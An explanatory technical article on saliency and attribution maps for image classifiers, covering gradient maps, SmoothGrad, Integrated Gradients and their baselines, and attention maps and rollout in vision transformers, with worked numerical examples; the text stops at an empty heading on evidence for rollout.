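# SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and attention maps as explanations of vision models

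## Image classifiers and the maps meant to explain them

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, gives each pixel or patch of an image a score meant to measure how much it mattered to a model's output. Researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map over the image to explain why a classifier chose a label. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients compute these scores from a network's derivatives. Attention maps use weights inside a vision transformer, a type of network that became a serious rival to older image models around 2020. Researchers are interested in these maps because accuracy on a test set measures how often a model is right, but not what it relies on.

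### Classifiers and logits

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns one number per class. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this literature, has red, green and blue values at each pixel, or 150,528 input numbers in total. Many of the models discussed below were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its most widely used version has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*).

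An image classifier takes an image x and gives each class c a raw score S_c(x), called a logit. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function then computes the probability of class c by dividing exp(S_c) by the sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k. This matters for explanation because the probability of one class depends on the logits of all the others. If a network gives "boat" a logit of 5, "lorry" 3 and "dog" 1, the probability of "boat" is about 87%. If the lorry logit falls to 1, the probability of "boat" rises to about 96%, although its own logit has not changed. A map of what affects the probability of "boat" therefore mixes evidence for the boat with evidence against the lorry.

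Until vision transformers arrived, most image classifiers were convolutional networks, and much of the evidence on attribution maps still comes from them. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) describes the standard design. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, t), sets negative responses to zero, and a pooling layer keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. The network stacks several such blocks and ends with fully connected layers that produce one score per class. Because each filter runs over every position, a pattern gives much the same response wherever it appears. The early layers combine only neighbouring pixels.

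### The plain gradient map

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the simplest attribution map for such a network, the plain gradient. The paper starts with a linear model, in which the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, S_c(x) = w·x + b, and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image x₀ a weighted sum approximates it. The weights of that approximation are the derivatives of S_c with respect to each pixel, taken at x₀, and together they form the gradient. Each entry is the rate at which the logit S_c changes with one colour value at one pixel.

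Computing a gradient map takes only one backward pass. During training, backpropagation works out how the error depends on the network's weights. For a gradient map, the weights stay fixed and the same procedure runs from one class logit back to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues then took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest value across the three colour channels, which leaves one non-negative number per pixel.

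How the map is drawn has a large effect on how it looks, so two maps of the same network can look different just because their colour scales differ. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) discusses several of these drawing choices. Using the absolute values of the gradients gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, possibly because the sign depends on context. For example, the gradients are negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. A few pixels also tend to have far higher gradients than the rest, so the map may come out almost entirely black unless the values are capped. Capping them at the 99th percentile was sufficient.

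### Noise and saturation

Gradient maps look grainy, with bright pixels clustered roughly around the object but many others scattered across the image for no apparent reason. Smilkov and colleagues accept that these maps could be accurate, since the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision. But they favour the explanation that the gradient fluctuates with tiny changes to the image. Networks are trained to produce the right outputs, which gives no reason to expect their gradients to vary smoothly. In a ReLU network, the gradient changes abruptly whenever a unit switches on or off.

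Smilkov and colleagues add a very small amount of random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to one image in a series of steps. The first and last images look the same to a person, and the network classifies every image in the series correctly. Yet the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values change significantly, even relative to the largest derivative in the whole image. A map computed from any one of these images therefore depends partly on which image happened to be used. However, the demonstration covers only one pixel of one image, and Smilkov and colleagues call the link between noisy gradients and noisy maps a conjecture.

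The other fault is saturation, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) defines as the flattening of the model's output around the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the plain gradient attributes none of the output to the input, although nothing else could have raised it. Similarly, when a network already gives "boat" a high score, small changes to the hull may not affect that score, even though removing the hull would.

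The same three researchers, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, had looked for this effect in a real network a year earlier, in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016). They used Inception, a 22-layer convolutional network, and a photograph that it labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.994. Most of the high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those regions, the probability rose slightly, to 0.997, so the pixels there had not been raising the score. The researchers also took thirty random ImageNet images and raised the brightness of each from black to its normal level. The output levelled off for all thirty, in most cases by the time the image reached about a fifth of its normal brightness.

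The logits flattened as well as the probabilities, so the fact that probabilities cannot exceed 1 does not fully explain the flattening. A flat brightness curve is still weaker evidence than it appears, because its slope adds up the effects of all pixels, and large effects of opposite sign can cancel. For the camera image, the average size of the gradients fell to nearly zero close to full brightness, which is evidence against cancellation there, although the measurement used probabilities rather than logits.

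SmoothGrad addresses the fluctuations by averaging plain gradients over copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients addresses saturation by adding up gradients along a path from a reference image, often black, to the image itself. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) presents SmoothGrad as a response to both faults, but Smilkov and colleagues proposed it only for the fluctuations and pointed to Integrated Gradients and similar methods for saturation. This division seems right, since averaging over noisy copies does little about saturation if they all lie in the same flat region.

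### The vision transformer

Attention maps need a different kind of network, the transformer, which came from language processing and works on a sequence of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to a sequence of image patches instead. The running example here is the paper's ViT-B/16 model (the "Base" size, with patches 16 pixels wide), at an input size of 224 by 224 pixels.

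The model first cuts the image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and a learned linear map turns these into a vector, called a token, which in this model also has 768 entries. The model then adds an extra token to the front of the sequence. This class token starts out the same for every image and collects the information needed for classification. Finally, the model adds a learned position vector to each of the 197 tokens, because nothing else in the sequence records where a patch came from.

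The tokens then pass through 12 layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens. A learned linear map gives every token i three shorter vectors: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. Roughly speaking, the query stands for what the token is looking for, the key for what it offers to others, and the value for the content it passes on. The model compares the query of token i with the key of every token j and converts the results into weights:

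A_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the softmax makes the weights positive and each row sum to 1. Token i receives the weighted sum of all the values, Σ_j A_ij v_j. If the class token's weight on a patch of water is 0.3, the sum includes 0.3 times that patch's value vector.

ViT-B/16 computes attention 12 times in parallel in every layer. Each parallel copy, called a head, has its own learned maps and works with vectors of length 768/12 = 64. Another learned map combines the outputs of the 12 heads. The model has 12 layers, so one image produces 12 × 12 = 144 attention matrices, each 197 by 197. In each matrix, the row of the class token contains 196 weights on patches, which can be drawn on the 14 by 14 grid as a coarse heat map. Attention maps differ in which matrices they use and how they combine them.

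Attention is only part of a layer. Its result does not replace the token but is added to it, through what engineers call a skip connection. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and a second skip connection adds that result as well. With LN for a step that rescales each vector, and MLP for the feed-forward network, a layer computes

z′ = attention(LN(z)) + z, and then z″ = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′.

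A token can carry information forward through a layer even when its attention weights are concentrated on other tokens. After the twelfth layer, a linear map computes the logits from the class token alone, without using the final states of the 196 patch tokens.

A vision transformer has far fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network. Any patch can exchange information with any other from the first layer on, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found heads in the lowest layers that already attend to most of the image. The plain gradient can still be computed, since a vision transformer has logits and derivatives like any other network. But a method that works well on one design may not work well on the other. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) observe in *Does Explainability Transfer?* that most evidence on attribution methods comes from convolutional networks.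 In their own benchmark, rankings of methods carried over only weakly.

### Faithfulness, localisation and usefulness

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a classifier that relied on water to recognise boats, on rails to recognise trains and on a copyright watermark to recognise horses. Such a model scores well on test photographs, where the boats are on water, but fails on a boat that sits on a trailer. Mucsányi and colleagues call such a cue spurious because it occurs with the label in the data without causing it.

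Suppose that, for the same photograph, one map of this classifier highlights the water and another highlights the hull. The water map is faithful, meaning it reflects what the model's output depends on, but it does badly on localisation, which measures whether a map falls on the labelled object. The hull map localises very well but does not reflect what the output depends on. Someone who chose the map that best outlined the boat would pick the hull map and miss the classifier's faulty reliance on water.

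Localisation is useful in itself, and early work treated it as a goal. Simonyan and colleagues turned their gradient maps into boxes around objects and entered them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained for that task. They added a colour-based segmentation step because a map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object. Even a perfectly faithful map therefore need not cover the whole object. A map can also be right to highlight areas outside the object. In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf, and they conclude that context can contribute to a prediction. Dosovitskiy and colleagues report that their model attends to regions relevant for classification, but this only describes where attention falls.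 A separate test is needed to show whether the label depends on those regions.

Such a test has to change the image and check whether the output changes. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues did this for the horse classifier in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). The classifier used a statistical summary of image features rather than a deep network. The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backward through the model. In certain horse pictures, the maps concentrated on a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had such a tag. Cutting it out weakened the "horse" decision considerably, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". This is strong evidence that the maps faithfully showed the model's reliance on the tag,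 and it does not depend on anyone's opinion of how a good map should look.

A map is useful if it helps a person or an automatic monitor catch an error, which requires more than faithfulness. In the boat example, a person has to notice that the map highlights the water and judge whether this is a fault or sensible context. That is hard to tell from a single picture of a boat at sea. A monitor that raises an alarm when a map looks unusual would miss the fault, because the water is highlighted in every ordinary boat picture.

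Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their own deep network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the borders to make pictures square, which in aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. They had looked through heat maps for all 20 classes in the dataset without noticing this. They discovered it only when they ran a clustering program over the maps, which grouped images by where the relevance lay. Changing the way they padded the pictures then strongly affected the network's output.

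## How SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients compute a map

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients both average plain gradients over many images. SmoothGrad uses noisy copies of the photograph, while Integrated Gradients uses images along a path from a reference image, called the baseline, to the photograph. Integrated Gradients also multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value, which changes what the scores measure. Both methods work on a trained network without retraining.

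### SmoothGrad

To explain the logit S_c of class c for an image x, the method of Smilkov and colleagues takes these steps:

1. Choose a noise level σ and a number of copies n.
2. Make n copies of the image. To every colour value in every copy, add an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. For each copy, compute the gradient of S_c with respect to the pixels. Keep the same class c throughout, even if the noise changes the predicted label of some copies.
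4. Average the n gradients pixel by pixel:

SG_c(x) = (1/n) Σ_k ∇S_c(x + ε_k), where k runs from 1 to n and ε_k is the noise in copy k.

5. Draw the averages as a picture, with the same choices about sign, colour channels and capping as for the plain gradient.

The noise level is usually a percentage of the range of pixel values, so if pixels run from 0 to 1, 10% noise means σ = 0.1. Smilkov and colleagues compared several levels on ImageNet photographs of gazelles, using the Inception v3 network. They found that 10% to 20% gave a reasonable balance between making the map sharp and keeping the structure of the image. They judged this by eye because they had no correct map to compare with. They also note that the best level varies from image to image.

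How much noise a given σ adds, relative to the image, depends on the scale of the pixels. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* uses 25 copies and σ = 0.15, which would be 15% noise on pixels that run from 0 to 1. But many programs rescale the pixels before running the network. Nishankar and colleagues, for example, subtract 0.485 from each red value and divide by 0.229, so red values span about 4.4 units. Applied after that rescaling, σ = 0.15 would be only about 3% noise. Two studies that report the same σ can therefore compute quite different maps.

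*AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that SmoothGrad is a Monte Carlo method, which estimates an average by random sampling. Adding noisy copies makes the estimate more accurate, but it cannot correct a badly chosen noise level, because the noise level determines which average the method estimates. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their pictures beyond 50 copies.

Noise has side effects too. Half of the noisy copies of a fully black pixel have a negative brightness, which no photograph could have. In convolutional networks, noise can also shift the gradient. A max-pooling layer passes the gradient back only to the largest response in each neighbourhood, and *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) describes how a noise spike can change which response is largest. If the gradient lands on slightly different pixels in each copy, the average will smear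 a sharp feature over several pixels, which may be part of why SmoothGrad maps look smooth.

#### Signed, absolute and squared gradients

The formula above averages signed gradients, so positive and negative values can cancel. Suppose a pixel's derivative is +1 in half of the copies and −1 in the other half. The average is 0, and so is its absolute value. If we take absolute values before averaging, the pixel scores 1. A common variant squares each gradient before averaging, which also gives 1.

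The signed average measures whether brightening the pixel consistently raises or lowers the logit across the noisy copies. The absolute and squared averages measure whether the logit is sensitive to the pixel, regardless of direction. Squaring also gives large gradients more weight, which increases the map's contrast.

Whether to keep the gradient's sign in the final map depends on the data. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits that are always white on black, where a positive gradient is evidence for the class. The sign is harder to interpret in ordinary photographs, where it depends on context.

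### The gradient of a blurred classifier

With an unlimited number of copies, SmoothGrad would give exactly the plain gradient of a different classifier, one whose score has been blurred. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, state this as a proposition. To see why it holds, define the blurred score of an image as the average score of its noisy copies:

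S̃_c(x) = E[S_c(x + ε)], where ε is normal noise with standard deviation σ.

Now take the gradient of both sides with respect to x. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so

∇S̃_c(x) = E[∇S_c(x + ε)].

The right-hand side is the expected value of SmoothGrad. Exchanging the gradient and the average is valid for a ReLU network because its logits are continuous and piecewise linear. If the score could jump, the gradients would not capture the jump and the two sides would differ.

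Averaging gradients as SmoothGrad does is equivalent to blurring the model's score function, not the photograph. The blur replaces the score of each image with an average over the scores of nearby images, just as a blur filter replaces each pixel with an average over nearby pixels. This rounds the sharp corners where ReLU units switch on or off, so the gradient no longer changes abruptly. The equivalence holds only when the gradients keep their signs, and fails if they are squared or converted to absolute values before averaging.

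SmoothGrad therefore describes the blurred classifier exactly but the real one only approximately. The difference may not matter if the noisy copies get much the same logits as the original photograph, but if many of them get a different label, the map describes a function that behaves differently from the network in use. Checking this takes little extra computation, since SmoothGrad already runs the network on every copy.

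SmoothGrad's average gradient for a pixel can also be understood without derivatives, as the pixel's slope in the linear model that best fits the classifier around the image. This follows from a result by Agarwal and colleagues (2021), reported in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*. C-LIME fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs on perturbed copies of an input, and it gives the same explanation as SmoothGrad in expectation when both methods use the same normal noise.

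### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline image x′ as well as the image x. Sundararajan and colleagues write F for the output under explanation, which in their paper is a probability between 0 and 1, though the formula works for a logit as well. The score of input i, meaning one colour value at one pixel, is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

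The network receives the baseline at α = 0 and the photograph at α = 1. With a black baseline, α = 0.3 gives the photograph at 30% of its brightness. The integral is the average derivative with respect to input i along this path, and the factor in front is the total change in that input.

No program can evaluate the integral exactly for a large network, so in practice the method works like this:

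1. Choose a baseline x′ and a number of steps m.
2. Form m images at equal intervals on the straight line from the baseline to the photograph: x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k from 1 to m.
3. Compute the gradient of F at each of these images.
4. Average the m gradients and multiply the average for each input by x_i − x′_i.
5. Add up all the scores and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If the two are too far apart, increase m and repeat.

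The comparison in step 5 uses completeness, the property that the exact scores sum to the output at the image minus the output at the baseline. Completeness follows from the chain rule. When α increases by a tiny amount, each input contributes its derivative times its own change, and the sum of these contributions is the change in F. Adding up these changes from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in F. Integrated Gradients adds up each input's contributions separately to get that input's score, so the scores sum to the same total.

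Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network because its output was highly nonlinear. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* uses 50 steps for every image.

If the check fails, the sum uses too few steps. Passing is weaker evidence because the check tests only the total, so a map that assigned the whole change in score to a single corner pixel would pass. Errors at individual pixels can also cancel, so the total may be accurate before the pixel values have converged.

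#### Slopes and shares

A linear model shows how the two methods' scores differ. If f(x) = w·x, the gradient is w everywhere, so noise makes no difference and SmoothGrad returns the weights. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients returns each weight times its input, w_i x_i. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) derives both results. A SmoothGrad score is therefore a rate, the change in output per unit of change in a pixel, while an Integrated Gradients score is an amount of output. If we measured pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every SmoothGrad score would be divided by 255, but the Integrated Gradients scores would stay the same.

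Multiplying by the input also affects how the map looks. Smilkov and colleagues warn that a black and white edge in a photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradients contain none. So a crisp outline in an Integrated Gradients map may come partly from the photograph.

Researchers often discard some of this information when they compare methods. Nishankar and colleagues, for example, take the absolute values of each map and rescale them to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. This puts all methods on one scale, but a pixel that lowered the model's output then looks the same as one that raised it equally, and the map's values no longer add up to the change in output.

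### What the baseline changes

With a black baseline, x′_i = 0 for every input. A black pixel also has x_i = 0, so the factor x_i − x′_i is zero and the pixel gets no credit, however large its gradient is. Smilkov and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises a black ball on a white background. A map that multiplies gradients by pixel values can never highlight that ball. The problem is milder for dark pixels that aren't fully black. For the same average gradient, a pixel of brightness 0.05 gets one twentieth of the credit of a white pixel.

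The zero is correct, because the formula measures how much each pixel contributed as the image changed from black to the photograph, and the black ball did not change. The zero does not mean that the ball did not matter to the classifier.

The baseline also affects what the sign of a score means. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method, with a black baseline, to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of the lesions got positive scores and their interiors negative ones. The researchers concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. But with a black baseline, a negative score means the pixel's brightness lowered the output. If a lesion is darker than its surroundings, the same pattern could mean that the network treats the dark interior as evidence of disease. A map with a lighter baseline would help distinguish between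 these two interpretations.

Several other baselines are possible, each with its own effects:

- A white baseline gives credit to the black ball, but now white pixels get none. Every baseline of a single colour has this problem with its own colour.
- A baseline of zeros is not always black. If a program first subtracts the average colour of the training images, as the rescaling in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark does, then zero stands for a dull grey, and it is pixels of that grey that get no credit.
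- Random noise matches few pixels exactly, so it has no single blind colour. However, its grain enters the map through the factor x_i − x′_i. Sundararajan and colleagues accept noise as a baseline but say that black may give cleaner pictures of edges.
- A blurred copy of the photograph keeps its rough layout and colours. The map then explains only what the finer detail added to the score.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the whole output. They add that a low score is not enough. A photograph of a microscope could be altered slightly so that the network gives "elephant" a score of zero, but a map that used it as the baseline could contain traces of the altered photograph. They therefore also want the baseline to contain no signal, which is a matter of judgement because no formula determines it. Averaging the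 maps from a black and a white baseline would prevent any colour from automatically getting zero, but the scores would then add up to the average of two differences, which is harder to explain to a user.

### An example with two inputs

Suppose a toy classifier computes the score for "boat" as f(a, b) = min(a + b, 1), where a is the amount of hull in a picture and b is the amount of sail. The score rises until a + b reaches 1 and then stays flat. A picture with a = 1 and b = 1 has a + b = 2, so f = 1.

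| Map | Score for a | Score for b | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | Effect of a tiny change at (1, 1) |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.5 | about 0.08 | about 0.08 | Average slope near (1, 1) |
| SmoothGrad, noise 1 | about 0.24 | about 0.24 | Average slope over a wider area |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Share of the rise in f from 0 to 1 |

The plain gradient is zero because the point lies on the flat part of f. Zero is the correct local sensitivity, because a little less hull would not change the score.

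For SmoothGrad, both derivatives are 1 in the noisy copies where a + b is below 1, and 0 in the rest. Each score is therefore the probability that the noisy sum is below 1. That sum has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of σ√2, so the probability is Φ(−1/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It equals 0.079 for σ = 0.5 and 0.24 for σ = 1. The scores need not add up to any particular total, so they can't be read as shares.

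At 20% noise, the top of the range that Smilkov and colleagues recommend, the probability is only about 0.0002 if the inputs run from 0 to 1. SmoothGrad would then give almost the same answer as the plain gradient. Independent noise also does little to dim real images, which have many more inputs. With σ = 0.2, the average of 150,528 colour values typically shifts by about 0.0005. Noise may still move an image off a flat region in other ways, for instance by disrupting fine textures, but it does not follow the path from black along which the score rose.

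The example also shows how much sampling error can remain. With σ = 0.5 and 50 copies, about four copies on average have a sum below 1. One run might include two such copies and give a score of 0.04, and the next might include six and give 0.12. A heat map can look stable even when the scores of individual pixels are this uncertain.

For Integrated Gradients, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α), where the sum is 2α. Both derivatives are 1 until α = 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so each integral is 0.5. Both inputs change by 1, so each score is also 0.5, and the scores add up to f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1. A numerical approximation needs enough steps to capture the corner at α = 0.5 accurately. With 20 steps, and with the slope at the corner taken as zero, each score is 0.45, so the total is 0.90, which is 10% below the value required by completeness. With 100 steps, the total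 is 0.98.

Removing only the hull leaves the score at 1, since f(0, 1) = 1, and the same is true of the sail. The score falls to 0 only if both are removed, so a share of 0.5 does not mean that removing the hull would halve the score. Integrated Gradients gives each part the same share because the hull and the sail grow together along the path. With the baseline (1, 0), a picture that already has a full hull, both shares would be 0, because the hull does not change along the path and adding the sail leaves the score at 1.

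### Combinations and variants

SmoothGrad's averaging works with any map that comes from gradients, including Integrated Gradients. The combined method computes a full Integrated Gradients map for each of several noisy copies of the photograph, then averages the maps. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* uses 25 steps for each of five noisy copies, which requires 125 gradients per image.

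The combined scores add up to the average output over the noisy copies minus the output at the baseline. In the hull and sail example with noise 0.5, they would be about 0.49 each, for a total of about 0.97. The combined scores therefore describe SmoothGrad's blurred classifier and depend on a baseline, as in Integrated Gradients. With a black baseline, a black pixel's scores in the individual copies are small, some positive and some negative, and largely cancel in the average.

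Smilkov and colleagues found that combining the two methods gave more coherent maps than Integrated Gradients alone. In a random sample of 200 images, they also judged SmoothGrad more coherent than either the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, with the largest improvement for objects on a uniform background. A coherent map was, for example, one that highlighted the object and not the background. These judgements are evidence about how the maps look and how well they locate the object. A faithful method would produce a less coherent map for the classifier that recognised boats by the water.

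Four other variants change what the method averages or which path it follows:

VarGrad computes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies instead of their mean, so it measures how much a pixel's derivative changes from copy to copy. Nishankar and colleagues describe it as a natural extension of SmoothGrad, but the two methods measure different things. In a linear model the derivatives never change, so VarGrad gives every pixel a score of zero, even those with the largest weights. The squared version of SmoothGrad, which averages the squared gradients, equals the square of the mean gradient plus the variance that VarGrad computes.

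Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients scores over many baselines, usually drawn at random from the training images. A single black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, and averaging over many baselines avoids this. The scores add up to the model's output for the image minus its average output for the baselines.

Guided IG keeps the two endpoints but replaces the straight line with a path that depends on the network. At each step it changes the pixels with the smallest derivatives, to avoid regions where large gradients would add noise to the map. The scores still satisfy completeness, because Sundararajan and colleagues' argument does not require a straight path.

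Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred version of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* uses 50 levels of blur. A black ball on a white background can now get credit, because its pixels change as the blur clears, but the middle of a large, evenly coloured area gets little credit because it hardly changes.

### Why gradients through a transformer show a patch grid

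In a vision transformer, maps from both methods often show a grid of squares the size of the patches. The cause lies mainly in the model's first operation. Write E for the learned matrix that turns each patch into a token, x_p for the pixels of patch p, and g_p for the gradient of the logit with respect to that patch's token. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

∂S_c/∂x_p = Eᵀ g_p.

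This formula has two visible effects on the map. First, brightness can jump at patch borders even where the photograph is smooth. All the pixels in a patch share the same g_p, and its size can differ sharply between neighbouring patches because it depends on how much each token affects the class token through the later layers. Second, every patch uses the same matrix E, so if a few of its patterns dominate, the same texture appears in patch after patch.

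A convolutional network with overlapping filters has no such hard borders, since neighbouring pixels share most of the filters that cover them. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compared two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, with the transformer ViT-B/16 after training them in the same way. Only the transformer's maps consistently had a visible patch structure. These maps show how a training image influenced a prediction, so they use gradients differently from SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, but the gradients pass through the same first layer.

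The gradients of convolutional networks can contain finer grids. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every other pixel twice and the pixels between them once, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) tested three ways of reducing these checkerboards on ImageNet models. All three lowered the gradient's total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring values differ, at every layer.

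SmoothGrad's noise and Integrated Gradients' path from black do not remove the patch grid, because the patch borders lie in the same place in every image averaged. In the examples in *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), both methods leave grid artefacts, which the paper attributes to the patch embedding and to how attention routes information. The paper's own method also shifts or rotates the image slightly, then reverses the movement in each map before averaging, so that the grid falls in a different place in each map.

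The grid is partly informative, because the network processes each patch as a unit at its first step, and a patch whose token has a large gradient has a strong local effect on the logit. But the square outlines come from where the network cuts the image, not from edges in the scene. Fine detail inside a patch also needs careful interpretation, because the learned matrix E affects it.

Transformers also distort gradients in a way unrelated to the grid. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2025) starts from the fact that, in an ordinary ReLU network, the output exactly equals the sum of every input and every bias (a constant that a layer adds), each multiplied by its gradient. Attention, layer normalisation and the smooth activation functions in transformers break this rule. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales each token to a standard size, so making the whole token slightly larger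 has almost no effect on the result. The gradient times the token is then close to zero, even though the token carries information that the network uses.

Integrated Gradients still satisfies completeness in such a network, because the proof requires only derivatives along the path, whatever the layer types. However, completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions and does not guarantee that they are divided usefully among the pixels. SmoothGrad has no corresponding sum to check, so an average of many distorted gradients can look smooth with no sign that anything is wrong.

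## How attention maps are made from a vision transformer

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients need dozens of backward passes for one map. The simplest attention map needs none, because a vision transformer already computes attention weights when it classifies an image. However, a weight only records how much of one token's value enters another token in one layer, not what that value contains or what later layers do with it. Most of the methods below are meant to supply some of this information.

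### Raw attention

Raw attention is the class token's row of weights in one layer, usually the last. The usual procedure averages this row over the heads, drops the class token's weight on itself, and draws the rest on the patch grid. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) enlarges such grids to the size of the photograph by interpolating between neighbouring values. The heat map's soft edges come from this interpolation, since the method gives only one score per patch.

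The last layer is a natural choice because the classifier uses only the class token's final state. But by then, the eleven earlier layers have mixed information from other tokens into each patch token. A large weight on the token at a boat's sail may mean that the class token is taking in information about the hull, which the sail's token received several layers earlier.

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured this problem in a small six-layer text transformer that predicts whether a sentence's verb is singular or plural from the words before it. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared these changes with the class token's attention weights. The average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, where each token still corresponds to one word. It was −0.11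 in the third layer and 0.29 in the last.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. The method treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one token to another. For a model with L layers, it takes these steps:

1. In each layer l, average the attention matrices of all heads to get a single matrix W_l.
2. Mix this matrix equally with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere: A_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I.
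3. Multiply the matrices of all layers, with the last layer on the left: R = A_L · … · A_2 · A_1.
4. Read the class token's row of R, drop the class token's own entry and arrange the rest on the patch grid.

The identity matrix in step 2 represents the skip connection around attention. If we ignore the value maps, a layer turns the tokens V into W V + V, which equals (W + I) V. Halving W + I makes each row sum to 1 again. Chefer and colleagues leave out the halving, so each layer's matrix is twice as large. With 12 layers, all scores are 4,096 times larger, but the map looks the same after rescaling.

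The matrix multiplication in step 3 adds up the shares of information carried by all the routes through which a patch could reach the class token. The share carried by one route is the product of the weights along it.

#### An example with two patches

For example, a model might have two layers, a class token and two patches. After averaging over heads, the attention rows in layer 1 are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for the class token, (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for patch 1 and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) for patch 2. In layer 2, the class token's row is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Raw attention from the last layer therefore gives patch 2 three times as much weight as patch 1.

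For rollout, we first mix in the identity matrix. The three rows in layer 1 become (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.15, 0.8), and the class token's row in layer 2 becomes (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Information from each patch can now reach the class token by three routes, depending on which token holds it between the layers:

| Token between the layers | Share from patch 1 | Share from patch 2 |
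|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| Patch 1 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 |
| Patch 2 | 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| Total | 0.315 | 0.305 |

The remaining 0.38 belongs to the class token. Patch 1 is now slightly ahead, mainly because layer 1 had already mixed much of it into the class token, which raw attention from layer 2 cannot show. Moving just 0.02 of the class token's weight in layer 2 from patch 1 to patch 2 would reverse the order again, so it is sensible to treat the two patches as mattering about equally. Rollout tends to even out the scores because each layer averages over the rows of the layer below. Here it has reduced a ratio of three to one to near equality.

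Rollout doesn't depend on which class is being explained. If the model gives "boat" a logit of 5 and "lorry" a logit of 3, rollout produces the same map for both, so the map can't show why the model scored "boat" higher.

#### Evidence for rollout

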